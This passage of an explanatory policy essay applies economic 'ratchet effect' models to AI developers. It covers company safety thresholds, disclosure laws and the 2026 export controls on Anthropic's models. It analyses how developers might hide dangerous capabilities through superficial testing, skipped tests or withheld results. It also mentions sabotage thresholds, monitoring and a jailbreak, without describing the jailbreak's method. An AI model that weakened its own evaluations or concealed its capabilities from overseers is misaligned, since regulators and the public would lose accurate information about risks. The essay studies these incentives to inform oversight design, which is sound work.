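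A firm with half those costs has less reason to hide them. It would like to cut 20 tonnes, so cutting only 8 would cost it $36 in the first year, while the looser standard would later save it only $4.75 a year. Ambec and Coria find that, under certain conditions, the firms with the lowest costs reveal them, while those with somewhat higher costs hide them. They also find that the regulator should start with a looser standard than it would choose for a single period, because more firms will then exceed it and so reveal their costs. Still more firms would exceed the standard if the regulator could promise to tighten it less afterwards.

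To see whether regulators respond this way, they looked at nitrogen oxide emissions from industrial boilers in Sweden between 1980 and 2012. Local authorities set a separate standard for each boiler. In 1992, Sweden also introduced a national tax on these emissions, but only for larger boilers. The authorities had no emissions data for the untaxed boilers.

The authorities revised standards more often for taxed boilers. Revisions made up 60 percent of the standards for taxed boilers and 41 percent for untaxed ones, and the difference remained after Ambec and Coria adjusted for boiler size, industry, county and year. Among taxed boilers, those that beat their standard by more than the median were also more likely to get a new standard.

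The evidence that the new standards were stricter is weaker. The first revision for a taxed boiler tightened the standard by about 14 milligrams per megajoule more than the first revision for an untaxed boiler, but there was no clear difference over all revisions. Beating the standard by a wide margin led to a tighter standard for boilers that were already running when the tax began, but not clearly for taxed boilers as a whole. There was even weak evidence that authorities were more lenient with older boilers whose owners had installed equipment to reduce emissions, perhaps to reward the investment.

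The Swedish data therefore support one half of the ratchet, in which the regulator learns from good performance and acts on it. Ambec and Coria offer only a model of the other half, in which firms anticipate this and do less. Many Swedish firms emitted less than their standards allowed, so the prospect of revision did not stop all of them from showing that they could cut emissions cheaply.

### Japanese televisions

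Japan's Top Runner Program gave manufacturers an unusually clear reason to hold back their most efficient televisions. For each category of television, the government found the most efficient set on the market and made its efficiency the standard for sets sold a few years later. A firm had to meet the standard only on average across its sales, but Amano and Ohashi treat it as a minimum because hardly any sets fell below it as the deadline approached. A manufacturer that launched an outstandingly efficient set before the government fixed the standard would raise it for its whole range and for its competitors.

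Amano and Ohashi studied the television standards that the government set around February 2009 and enforced from April 2012. Their data cover 854 models, and six manufacturers accounted for 97 percent of sales. The program had set standards twice before, so the firms knew how it worked. They also expected this round to be the last, which meant they could improve their sets afterwards without worrying about the next standard.

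The efficiency of the best new models jumped at about the time the government fixed the standard, as one would expect if manufacturers had been holding back better sets. But the jump appeared only among full-HD sets, and the data do not show what the firms had in their laboratories. A new component that happened to become available in early 2009 could have produced a similar pattern.

To separate these explanations, Amano and Ohashi estimated what consumers would pay for efficiency and what it cost each firm to provide, then simulated what the firms would have sold without the standard. According to the simulation, every manufacturer of full-HD sets offered less efficient models before February 2009 than it would have if the standard had not depended on them. This estimate of hiding relies on simplifying assumptions, for example that firms expected the best set on sale at any moment to determine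 the final standard.

Manufacturers of other sets did not hold back efficient models in the simulation, even though a tighter standard would have reduced their later profits too. Amano and Ohashi attribute this to the sets' older technology. Efficient versions were already cheap to make, so the firms preferred to sell them right away. Full-HD technology was still expensive and improving, so waiting was more attractive.

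Some firms welcome tighter rules because the rules would hurt their rivals more, but Amano and Ohashi found no sign of this in either group. They also warn against judging such a program by comparing products before and after it. If firms hold back improvements until the government sets the standard, the program will seem to have produced more progress than it did.

### When a firm cannot leave

Competition almost eliminated hiding in the laboratory, but the Japanese manufacturers appear to have held back even though they were competing with one another. Able workers in the experiment could move to another firm if theirs raised the rent, whereas a television maker could not choose another regulator unless it stopped selling in Japan. When firms in the experiment had a choice of workers, hiding became risky because the relationship might end before the worker benefited from it. A television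 maker, however, could be sure that the 2012 standard would apply to it. Competition for customers can still discourage hiding, because a firm that keeps a better product off the market loses sales, and this seems to have been enough to prevent hiding for the older sets.

Hiding involved a sacrifice in all of these settings. The tyre workers gave up wages, the students gave up points, and a manufacturer that held back an efficient television gave up sales. An AI developer might avoid most of this sacrifice, because it can sell a capable model while keeping a worrying test result to itself.

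## How a reported capability leads to stricter rules

When a pieceworker earned too much, management cut his rate. A worrying test result from an AI model involves more decisions. Someone has to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, and someone has to impose the safeguards required at that threshold. The company or a government may then also change the rules. Only the requirements they add because of the report are part of the ratchet effect.

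### Thresholds in company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish the thresholds they apply to their own models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was last revised on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on December 2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

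| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | Fixed in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Filters, controlled access and security at least as strong as the present ones | Details of the measures |
| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists needed to develop one | The same protections for a wider range of uses | Which uses |
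| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Security research, logs of critical AI development, alignment tests | Stronger measures, which Anthropic recommends to the industry but does not promise |
| OpenAI: High | Significantly increase an existing risk, for example by automating cyberattacks | Security controls and, for weapons and hacking, protection against misuse before release | Which safeguards are sufficient |
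| OpenAI: Critical | Create a new kind of threat, such as a highly dangerous new pathogen | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | The safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: weapons, hacking, manipulation | Add to the expected harm on a severe scale | A recommended security level and a written argument for safety before release | Safeguards on the released model |
| Google DeepMind: automated research | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | A higher recommended security level | Whether Google adopts it if the rest of the field does not |

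Anthropic has another threshold for AI systems with enough responsibility and access that they could plausibly commit serious sabotage. For these systems, it mainly promises to publish what it knows about them and how it monitors them.

The last column of the table shows where a ratchet effect could arise. Google DeepMind writes that it may wait until a model reaches a given level to choose specific safeguards, based on the threats at that time. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or what safeguards the model will then need. A developer with such a policy knows that finding a model has crossed a threshold will add to its burdens, but not by how much.

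OpenAI's framework leaves the most unspecified at its Critical level. In 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026, when it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it was still working out stricter security requirements. It did not halt all work on the model, but it added extra monitoring. The framework had called for safeguards during development without specifying this monitoring, so the monitoring was partly an existing requirement and partly a new one produced by the ratchet effect.

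### Who decides that a model has crossed

All three companies make this decision themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function".

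Test scores alone do not determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed one, but makes the final decision by weighing all the evidence. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. If a model triggers an alert but the company concludes that the model is still far from that level, the company may move the alert threshold.

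Whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research is still partly a matter of judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models of this strength, and so took on some of the burden that crossing the threshold would have brought.

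In November, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the current version of the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A document dated the day before had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. The policy automatically requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a particular model that has crossed the threshold. Otherwise, a review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic could therefore announce that it had met the threshold without triggering an automatic review.

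### Companies move their own thresholds

In March 2025, Anthropic promised to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. A finding about one model would then lead to a review of the terms for the next. This is close to a written promise of a ratchet, except that the review could also loosen the terms.

Some later changes probably made thresholds harder to reach. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, a model crossed the upper weapons threshold if it gave substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme, for instance by speeding up existing work. Under the current wording, a model crosses it only if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. A model could speed up a state programme without being able to replace such a specialist. Anthropic said it revised the wording in May 2026 to track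 the threat more closely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes made since the previous report to this threshold and to the one for automated research.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, has tightened its rules for later models. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article about the April update, the company now tracks some risks earlier and has raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. These changes are a ratchet only if the company made them because of what it learned from its own tests.

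OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow weaker safeguards when a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model with less protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under such rules, the first developer to report a capability may face stricter requirements than those that follow.

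### What the law requires developers to report

Company thresholds now have some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to the passage METR quotes, the framework must describe the thresholds a developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers still choose these thresholds themselves, so they can decide how dangerous a model must be before the framework requires any action. But a developer can break the law by ignoring a commitment it has published.

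As enacted, the law also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A high score on a dangerous-capability test does not count as an incident. The law does not let the state block a model because of what a developer reports. It penalizes developers up to $1 million per violation for breaking the disclosure rules or failing to follow the published framework.

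Reports could still cause a ratchet through the legislature. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has learned about, without identifying the developers. Another agency must advise lawmakers on whether to update the law's definitions. If lawmakers respond with stricter rules, these will apply to every developer the law covers, so keeping quiet will not protect a developer from rules prompted by its competitors' reports.

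New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. As in California, these disclosures give lawmakers evidence they could use to justify stricter rules later.

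The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most advanced models. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

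The Code also requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. When a model reaches the top tier, the developer must add a higher one. This requirement resembles a ratchet, although the developer writes the new tier itself and knows in advance that it will have to add one.

The Commission has stronger powers than California. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. When it considers this necessary, it can request that a developer add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act does not specify which capabilities call for which step, so a developer that reports an alarming result to the AI Office cannot predict what the Commission will request.

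### Washington's response to Mythos

The US government had no settled procedure for dangerous models when Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April 2026. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces the administration's later measures to that disclosure.

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* recounts that President Trump delayed the first attempt at a response, an executive order that would have set up voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases. He said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. On June 2 he signed a slimmer order that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developers agreed. The order stated that the relevant section did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing,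 preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. At this point Anthropic's disclosure had led to a new burden that was optional and did not single out Anthropic.

In the second week of June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company had tightly restricted because of its hacking ability. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic complied by taking both offline for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the directive did not specify the government's national security concerns.

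Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the models had not been under any export controls before the order. The department most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It had often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China. The Anthropic order was far broader because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

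On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Miller (2026) reported on June 30 that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models after a review. The controls had lasted 18 days.

OpenAI had a milder experience. It showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it, and the government asked for a limited release. On June 26, OpenAI made the model available only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The administration approved a general launch on July 8. In early August, the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework the June order had called for, but it did not publish the framework.

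### The debate over de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created it. The government now influences who gets early access to a model and when the public can use it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so its consent may not have been entirely free.

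A White House spokesman, however, told Axios that the administration was working with the industry to balance innovation with national security. The June order does state that it does not impose licensing, and the controls on Anthropic were temporary. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that another administration might have done the same with Mythos. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of any check on the president's power.

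The disclaimer in the June order was also narrower than it sounded. The quoted text states only that one section of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, although Axios describes the order as barring it. The Commerce Department could therefore still use powers it already had under other laws. A developer that took the order as a promise would have learned of these limits ten days later.

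The ratchet effect depends less on whether this counts as licensing than on whether developers can know the terms beforehand. A licensing law with published tests and consequences could impose a heavy burden, but most of that burden would be fixed and tied to a known threshold. Under an unpublished framework, backed by the possibility of another private letter, a developer has to guess what the government will do with the next result. This was part of Anthropic's complaint. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

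### Was the Anthropic episode a ratchet?

On one reading, Anthropic was in the same position as the tyre workers who earned $12 a day. It revealed in April what its models could do, and two months later had to withdraw two of them under restrictions that nobody had applied to an AI model in public use before.

The immediate trigger, however, was an outsider's finding. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way to get around safeguards, in Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive told officials, who worried that attackers could use the jailbreak for cyberattacks. The finding was about how well Anthropic had protected the model, and Anthropic had not reported it.

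In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official also blamed the way Anthropic handled the vulnerabilities, saying it had damaged the government's trust. If that is right, Anthropic might have avoided the controls by responding better, however capable its models were.

On this reading, capability still mattered, because jailbreaking a weak model does little harm. According to Anthropic, the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months, yet the directive covered only the two newest and most capable ones. This could mean that officials were reacting to what they already knew about Mythos, or to Anthropic itself. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was targeting the company.

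Other developers would draw different lessons from these explanations. If Anthropic suffered for disclosing a dangerous capability, its competitors have a reason to disclose less. If it suffered for weak safeguards and a poor response, silence in April would not have helped, because the Amazon researcher could still have found the jailbreak in June. A developer might then prefer to keep outside researchers away from its AI systems. That would also hide problems, but in a different way from the one in the economic models.

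The public evidence about the June 12 directive fits the second explanation better. But that evidence is weak, because the government has not published the directive and the official who blamed Anthropic had an interest in justifying the government's actions. The June 2 order is a better example of rules tightening after a capability disclosure, although participation was voluntary.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 may be the closest of the three to a ratchet. OpenAI showed the government what the model could do, and the government responded by asking for a limit that no published rule required. But the limit lasted only 12 days, and OpenAI had known since June 2 that the government might want up to a month to examine a model, so it could already have expected most of that delay.

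## Applying the model to AI developers

The regulated firm in Laffont and Tirole's model hides its efficiency for five reasons. The firm knows how efficient it is and the regulator does not. Its efficiency stays the same from one period to the next. The regulator cannot promise to ignore what it learns. The firm loses little by hiding its efficiency, and it expects to still be there next period. When the model is applied to an AI developer, a dangerous capability corresponds to efficiency, test results to the firm's accounts, and a government to the regulator. The developer's situation is similar to the firm's in some of these five respects and very different in others.

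### What the developer knows

Developers know much more about their models than governments do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for emerging risks and how well their safeguards work. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) adds that developers usually keep their training data, model designs and training methods private. Trade-secret protections often prevent a regulator from inspecting these, so it may have to judge a model only by how the model responds to questions. The regulator must also prove that a developer broke the rules, which makes evasion easier.

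The gap is probably widest for models that the public cannot use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold. An outsider who tested only the public models would underestimate what either company could do.

But a regulator also needs to know things that the developer may not. The danger of a capability depends partly on who would use it and what they could already do without it, and a security agency may understand this better than an AI company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers may lack information about the effects of their models after release, especially when anyone can download the models. The developer's main advantage is knowing how its model scored and how hard the testers tried.

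### Whether the capability lasts

A firm has a reason to disguise its accounts only if its efficiency carries over to some degree from one period to the next, because otherwise the regulator couldn't use this year's accounts to predict next year's performance. AI developers replace their models often, but the new model is usually at least as capable as the old one. A report that today's model can break into computer systems is therefore strong evidence that its successor will be able to as well.

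Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators must infer future models' capabilities from current models. Companies therefore look for "precursor" capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This approach can fail because a dangerous capability may appear at the same time as its supposed precursor, or without it.

Rapid progress also limits how much a developer can gain by hiding a dangerous capability. A machinist could hide his top speed for years, but if a competitor's model is likely to show the same capability in six months, a developer that hides it now may delay stricter rules by only that long. Even that delay could be worth a lot to a company racing its competitors.

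However, managers cut the piece rate for a particular job, while a law passed because of one AI model would probably apply to all later ones. A developer could therefore fear the consequences of reporting a dangerous capability even if it had no idea what its next model would be able to do.

### Whether the regulator can bind itself

Laffont and Tirole's main example, that one administration cannot bind the next, applies to AI as much as to any other industry. Even a single administration can change course quickly, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

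Some developers openly expect the terms to change. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed rules for developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These rules depend on computing power and money, so a developer could not escape them by reporting a low capability score. But the framework added that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. If developers expect lawmakers to adopt such a threshold, they already have some reason to be careful about what they report.

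Written company policies do not fix the consequences of a capability finding for long either. According to GovAI, the old version of Anthropic's policy specified which safety and security measures the company would need at each capability level. Staff could therefore estimate the burden a finding would place on the company. Anthropic then replaced that version in what GovAI calls the policy's most significant update yet.

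Some evidence suggests that developers worry about how governments will react. On October 26, Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs to sell shares to the American public. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company warned investors its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This is weak evidence of a ratchet, because companies list many unlikely risks in these filings and the warning concerned Anthropic's views on safety, not its test results.

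During the June dispute over Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) interviewed David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst who thought such reactive regulation had a "chilling effect" on research. The article suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, but OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 ten days later. Even if OpenAI had held the model back, that would not have meant it was hiding the model's capabilities.

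### What hiding costs

A regulated firm has to perform a little worse to hide its efficiency, but an AI developer can hide a test result and still sell the same model at the same price. However, the developer gives up the benefits of openness, such as customers' trust, and risks getting caught.

Selling the model increases the risk of exposure. Nobody can see how fast a machinist could work if he chose to, but users can test what a model can do. Some of them will look for dangerous capabilities, as the Amazon researcher did with Fable 5. Exposure is still far from certain, because safeguards may keep users from reaching the capability, and criminals who find it have good reason to keep quiet.

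A developer that uses a model only internally avoids this kind of exposure. According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to reserve their most advanced models for internal use. They were worried about safety, and nothing in the article suggests that they wanted to hide anything from regulators. But fewer outsiders could check what the models can do if they weren't released.

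Even then, the developer could not be sure of keeping a secret. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates talked to Axios for that article. Unreleased models also caused the break-in at Hugging Face, which revealed more about their hacking ability than OpenAI had planned to show.

### Whether the developer expects to be there

Large AI developers expect to be around for a long time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion. A company that has promised to spend that much must care about future rules. A small developer that is running out of money may care only about getting its next model to market, because a firm that is about to close has no reason to fear next year's terms.

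The race between developers makes the model harder to apply. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its core plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if that plan failed. A developer that believes this may worry more about a three-month delay now than about strict rules in two years. It could still hide a result, but it would do so to avoid safeguards already in force.

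In Laffont and Tirole's model, a reward for honesty fails because the firm can quit. A large AI developer would find it much harder to leave its home market. It would also have trouble falsely claiming a dangerous capability, because the regulator could ask for a demonstration. Ding similarly assumes, in his model of safety warnings, that only a laboratory with verifiable evidence of a danger can issue a warning.

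A reward for reporting dangerous capabilities might work better than Laffont and Tirole's result suggests, because claims that a model is dangerous are much easier to check than claims that it is harmless. One successful cyberattack in a test proves that the model can carry one out, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

### A regulator that wants less danger

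In the economic models, the party setting the terms benefits from the ability that the worker or firm hides. The factory wanted more pieces, and Laffont and Tirole's regulator wanted cheaper projects. A regulator of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, wants less harm. When a machinist hides his speed, his employer loses some output, but when a developer hides that its model can help make a weapon, people may get access to the model without adequate safeguards, and the victims could be people who have never used it.

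An AI regulator therefore has a better reason to tighten the terms than a regulator that only wants to save money. If it promised never to act on what developers told it, they might report honestly, but their reports would be much less useful. So society may be better off accepting some ratchet effect, even though it encourages developers to hide some dangerous capabilities.

Developers can also respond to the threat of stricter rules by making their models less dangerous, for instance by leaving material about viruses out of the training data. A regulator would often welcome a model that really was worse at designing weapons, whereas a factory owner would be unhappy if his workers really became slower. A drop in reported capabilities after a rule change therefore does not alone show that developers are hiding anything.

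The older models may apply better to another kind of secret, how cheaply a developer can make its AI systems safe. When OpenAI disclosed how much computing power its monitoring took, it gave regulators a figure they could use to argue that every developer can afford monitoring. Swedish authorities drew similar conclusions about boilers from their emissions. A developer that expected regulators to make this argument could keep its cheapest safeguards secret.

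### When the developer does not know either

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm knows from the start how efficient it is, but a developer often doesn't know what its AI system can do before testing it. Bhaskar and Mailath's model is closer to this situation, because neither the employer nor the worker knows at first how hard the job is.

Bhaskar and Mailath proved that if a worker secretly shirks when the employer expects effort, the employer will on average come to think the job is harder than the worker does. The worker can then expect to gain from the next terms the employer offers.

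For an AI developer, trying corresponds to elicitation. Suppose that a developer and a regulator both think there is a 50 percent chance that a new model can carry out serious cyberattacks. If it can, a thorough test will show this 80 percent of the time and a superficial one only 20 percent of the time. Neither test ever gives a false alarm. (These numbers are invented.)

The developer runs the superficial test, finds nothing and reports the result. If the regulator assumes that the test was thorough, it will now put the chance that the model is dangerous at only 17 percent. The developer knows how weak the test was and puts the chance at 44 percent, so it has misled the regulator without knowing what its model can do.

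The superficial test could also have found the capability, and then the regulator would have known for certain that it existed. But averaged over both possible results, the regulator's estimate falls from 50 percent to 25 percent, while the developer's stays at 50 percent.

A regulator that expects superficial testing will still see a 44 percent chance of danger after a clean result. A developer that tested thoroughly and found nothing will get no credit for it unless it can prove how thorough the test was, so it has less reason to pay for such a test next time.

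In Bhaskar and Mailath's model, the employer deals with shirking by making pay depend more on results. The worker then benefits more from knowing that the job is easier than the employer thinks, so he has more to gain by shirking in the period before. The employer must then strengthen the incentives in that period too, and so on back to the start, which is why the problem grows with the length of the relationship. In one example, they showed that without this feedback, the gain from shirking once would stay below a fixed limit however long the relationship lasted.

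Hiding by AI developers need not get worse over time. It does in Bhaskar and Mailath's model because the employer offers increasingly strong rewards for good results, whereas regulators do not normally reward developers for finding dangerous capabilities. But without such a reward, a developer also has less to lose than the worker if it does its testing badly. And the regulator may never catch up, since each new model brings new uncertainty.

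The worker's incentive can also reverse. Bhaskar and Mailath assume that the worker's opportunities elsewhere depend little on what the employer learns. If they depended heavily on it, for example because other employers judged his talent from the same results, he might work hard even for a fixed wage. Customers and investors pay AI developers for capable models, so some developers may be closer to this case.

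### The fixed threshold cost and the ratchet cost

A developer that reports a dangerous capability may incur both the fixed threshold cost, S, and the ratchet cost, R. S can be large. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's finding that nine of twelve company safety policies contained conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development.

R depends on what the developer expects. If it thinks its report has a 40 percent chance of leading to new rules that would cost it $250 million, R is $100 million.

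Hiding a result is an example of the ratchet effect only if the developer does it to escape R. Hiding a result to escape S is ordinary threshold avoidance, as when a company stops hiring at 49 employees because a law applies from 50.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell which cost motivated a developer to hide a capability, because hiding it usually avoids both. The two are easier to separate when no threshold covers the capability, since S is then close to zero. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold in April 2026, and the company still disclosed what Mythos Preview could do, so fear of stricter rules evidently did not stop it. But this was before the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, and the company may have expected R to be small.

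### When hiding pays

The condition in this part is this reference's own derivation and does not come from a published model. It uses four more quantities:

- B is the benefit of openness, which the developer loses if it hides the capability.
- p is the chance that someone exposes the hidden capability.
- F is the penalty for having hidden it.
- d is how much the developer values the next period relative to this one.

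A developer that reports gains B, pays S now and pays R in the next period:

reporting = B − S − dR

A developer that hides the capability gets nothing and pays nothing if nobody finds out. If someone does, it has to pay S and R anyway, plus the penalty:

hiding = −p(S + dR + F)

Hiding is the better choice when its value is higher than that of reporting, which simplifies to

(1 − p)(S + dR) > B + pF

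The left side is the burden the developer can expect to escape. The right side is the benefit the developer gives up plus the penalty it risks.

Suppose that S is 40, R is 100, d is 0.9, B is 30, p is 0.3 and F is 50, with costs and benefits in millions of dollars. The developer expects to escape a $91 million burden by hiding, and it gives up or risks $45 million, so hiding pays. The table shows what happens if some of these invented numbers change.

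| Change | Burden escaped | Benefit lost plus expected penalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 45 | Hide |
| The report does not affect later rules (R = 0) | 28 | 45 | Report |
| Existing rules require nothing (S = 0) | 63 | 45 | Hide |
| Existing rules are costly but will not change (S = 100, R = 0) | 70 | 45 | Hide |
| The developer cares little about the future (d = 0.2) | 42 | 45 | Report |
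| Exposure is more likely than not (p = 0.6) | 52 | 60 | Report |

With the original numbers, the existing safeguards alone do not give the developer enough reason to hide the capability. Hiding it becomes worthwhile only when the ratchet cost, R, exceeds about 27. When S is 100 and R is zero, the developer hides the capability even though it does not fear new rules, so this is not a ratchet effect.

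With R at 100, a developer does better by reporting once p, the chance of exposure, exceeds about 0.56. If that chance is 60 percent for a model it sells and 10 percent for a model it uses only internally, it would report the capability if it sold the model. If it kept the model for internal use, it could expect to avoid a burden of 117 by hiding the capability, while giving up or risking only 35.

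R should include only the rules that the developer's own report would bring about. If there is a 75 percent chance that a competitor's report will lead to the same rules anyway, hiding spares the developer an expected burden of only about 44, and reporting becomes slightly better than hiding. A developer that believes it is far ahead of its competitors cannot count on them to report first, so it has more to gain by staying quiet.

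In Ding's model, such a developer has another reason to keep quiet. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most when a warning prompts a rival to speed up, so they withhold warnings more often. In the condition above, this loss would reduce B, and if B fell from 30 to 10, hiding would be the better choice even with R at zero, by 28 to 25. Competition can therefore produce behaviour that looks like the ratchet effect even when nobody expects the rules to change.

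The same condition can describe a developer deciding whether to test its model. Suppose that testing is free, the developer must report whatever it finds, and a clean result brings no benefit. The costs and benefits then arise only if the model is dangerous, so the probability that it is dangerous multiplies both sides of the condition and cancels out. The penalty, F, may be lower for a developer that did not test, because it is hard to punish a company for concealing something it did not know. If F falls to zero and the other numbers stay the same, the developer will prefer not to test unless the chance of exposure is above about 77 percent.

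## Ways to under-report, and the evidence for each

A developer can under-report a capability by skipping a test, running it with little effort, reading an unclear result as a sign of safety, or withholding a result. Developers also do all of these things for reasons other than hiding capabilities. Testing costs money, launch dates are tight, rivals read published reports, and often no law requires a developer to publish anything.

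### Not testing

A law that makes developers disclose what they find is the obvious remedy for hiding, but it can backfire, as economists who study product safety have known for some time. In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2012) modelled firms that do not know how risky their products are but can pay to find out.

Suppose that a product is equally likely to be safe or risky, and that customers would pay $100 for it if they knew it was safe, $60 if they knew it was risky, and $80 if they knew nothing. If a firm must disclose whatever it learns, testing will get it $100 half the time and $60 half the time. That averages $80, the same as it would get without testing, so the test is a waste of money. A firm that may stay silent can announce good news and sell at $100. If the news is bad, it can say nothing and still get about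 $80, as long as customers can't tell it apart from the many firms that never tested. It averages about $90, so it will test if the test costs less than about $10 per product sold.

Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory disclosure is better than voluntary disclosure if what firms know is held fixed, because the information is useful to customers. But firms learn more when they can withhold bad news, and this can make voluntary disclosure better overall. These results also hold if firms are liable only for negligence. If firms have to pay for all the harm their products cause, the two rules have the same effect, because a firm then bears the cost of the risk whatever its customers believe.

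AI differs from this model because customers often want the same ability that worries a regulator. An AI system that can find flaws in software, for example, is useful to the people who maintain that software. Finding such an ability is bad news for the developer mostly because of the safeguards and rules that follow, and the prospect of stricter rules can determine whether the developer tests at all.

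The next example was invented for this reference. It reuses the made-up figures from the condition for hiding: existing safeguards cost $40 million, stricter rules would cost $100 million next period (worth $90 million today), openness brings a benefit of $30 million, and outsiders discover an unreported capability 30 percent of the time. It also assumes that the AI model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, a clean test result is worth $20 million in customers' trust, the test is free and always right, and nobody can punish a developer for failing to report what it never looked for.

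| Situation | Expected value of testing | Expected value of not testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must disclose, and a report leads to stricter rules | −40 | −19.5 | Do not test |
| Must disclose, but the rules will not change | +5 | −6 | Test |
| May stay silent, and a report leads to stricter rules | −9.5 | −19.5 | Test, and hide a bad result |

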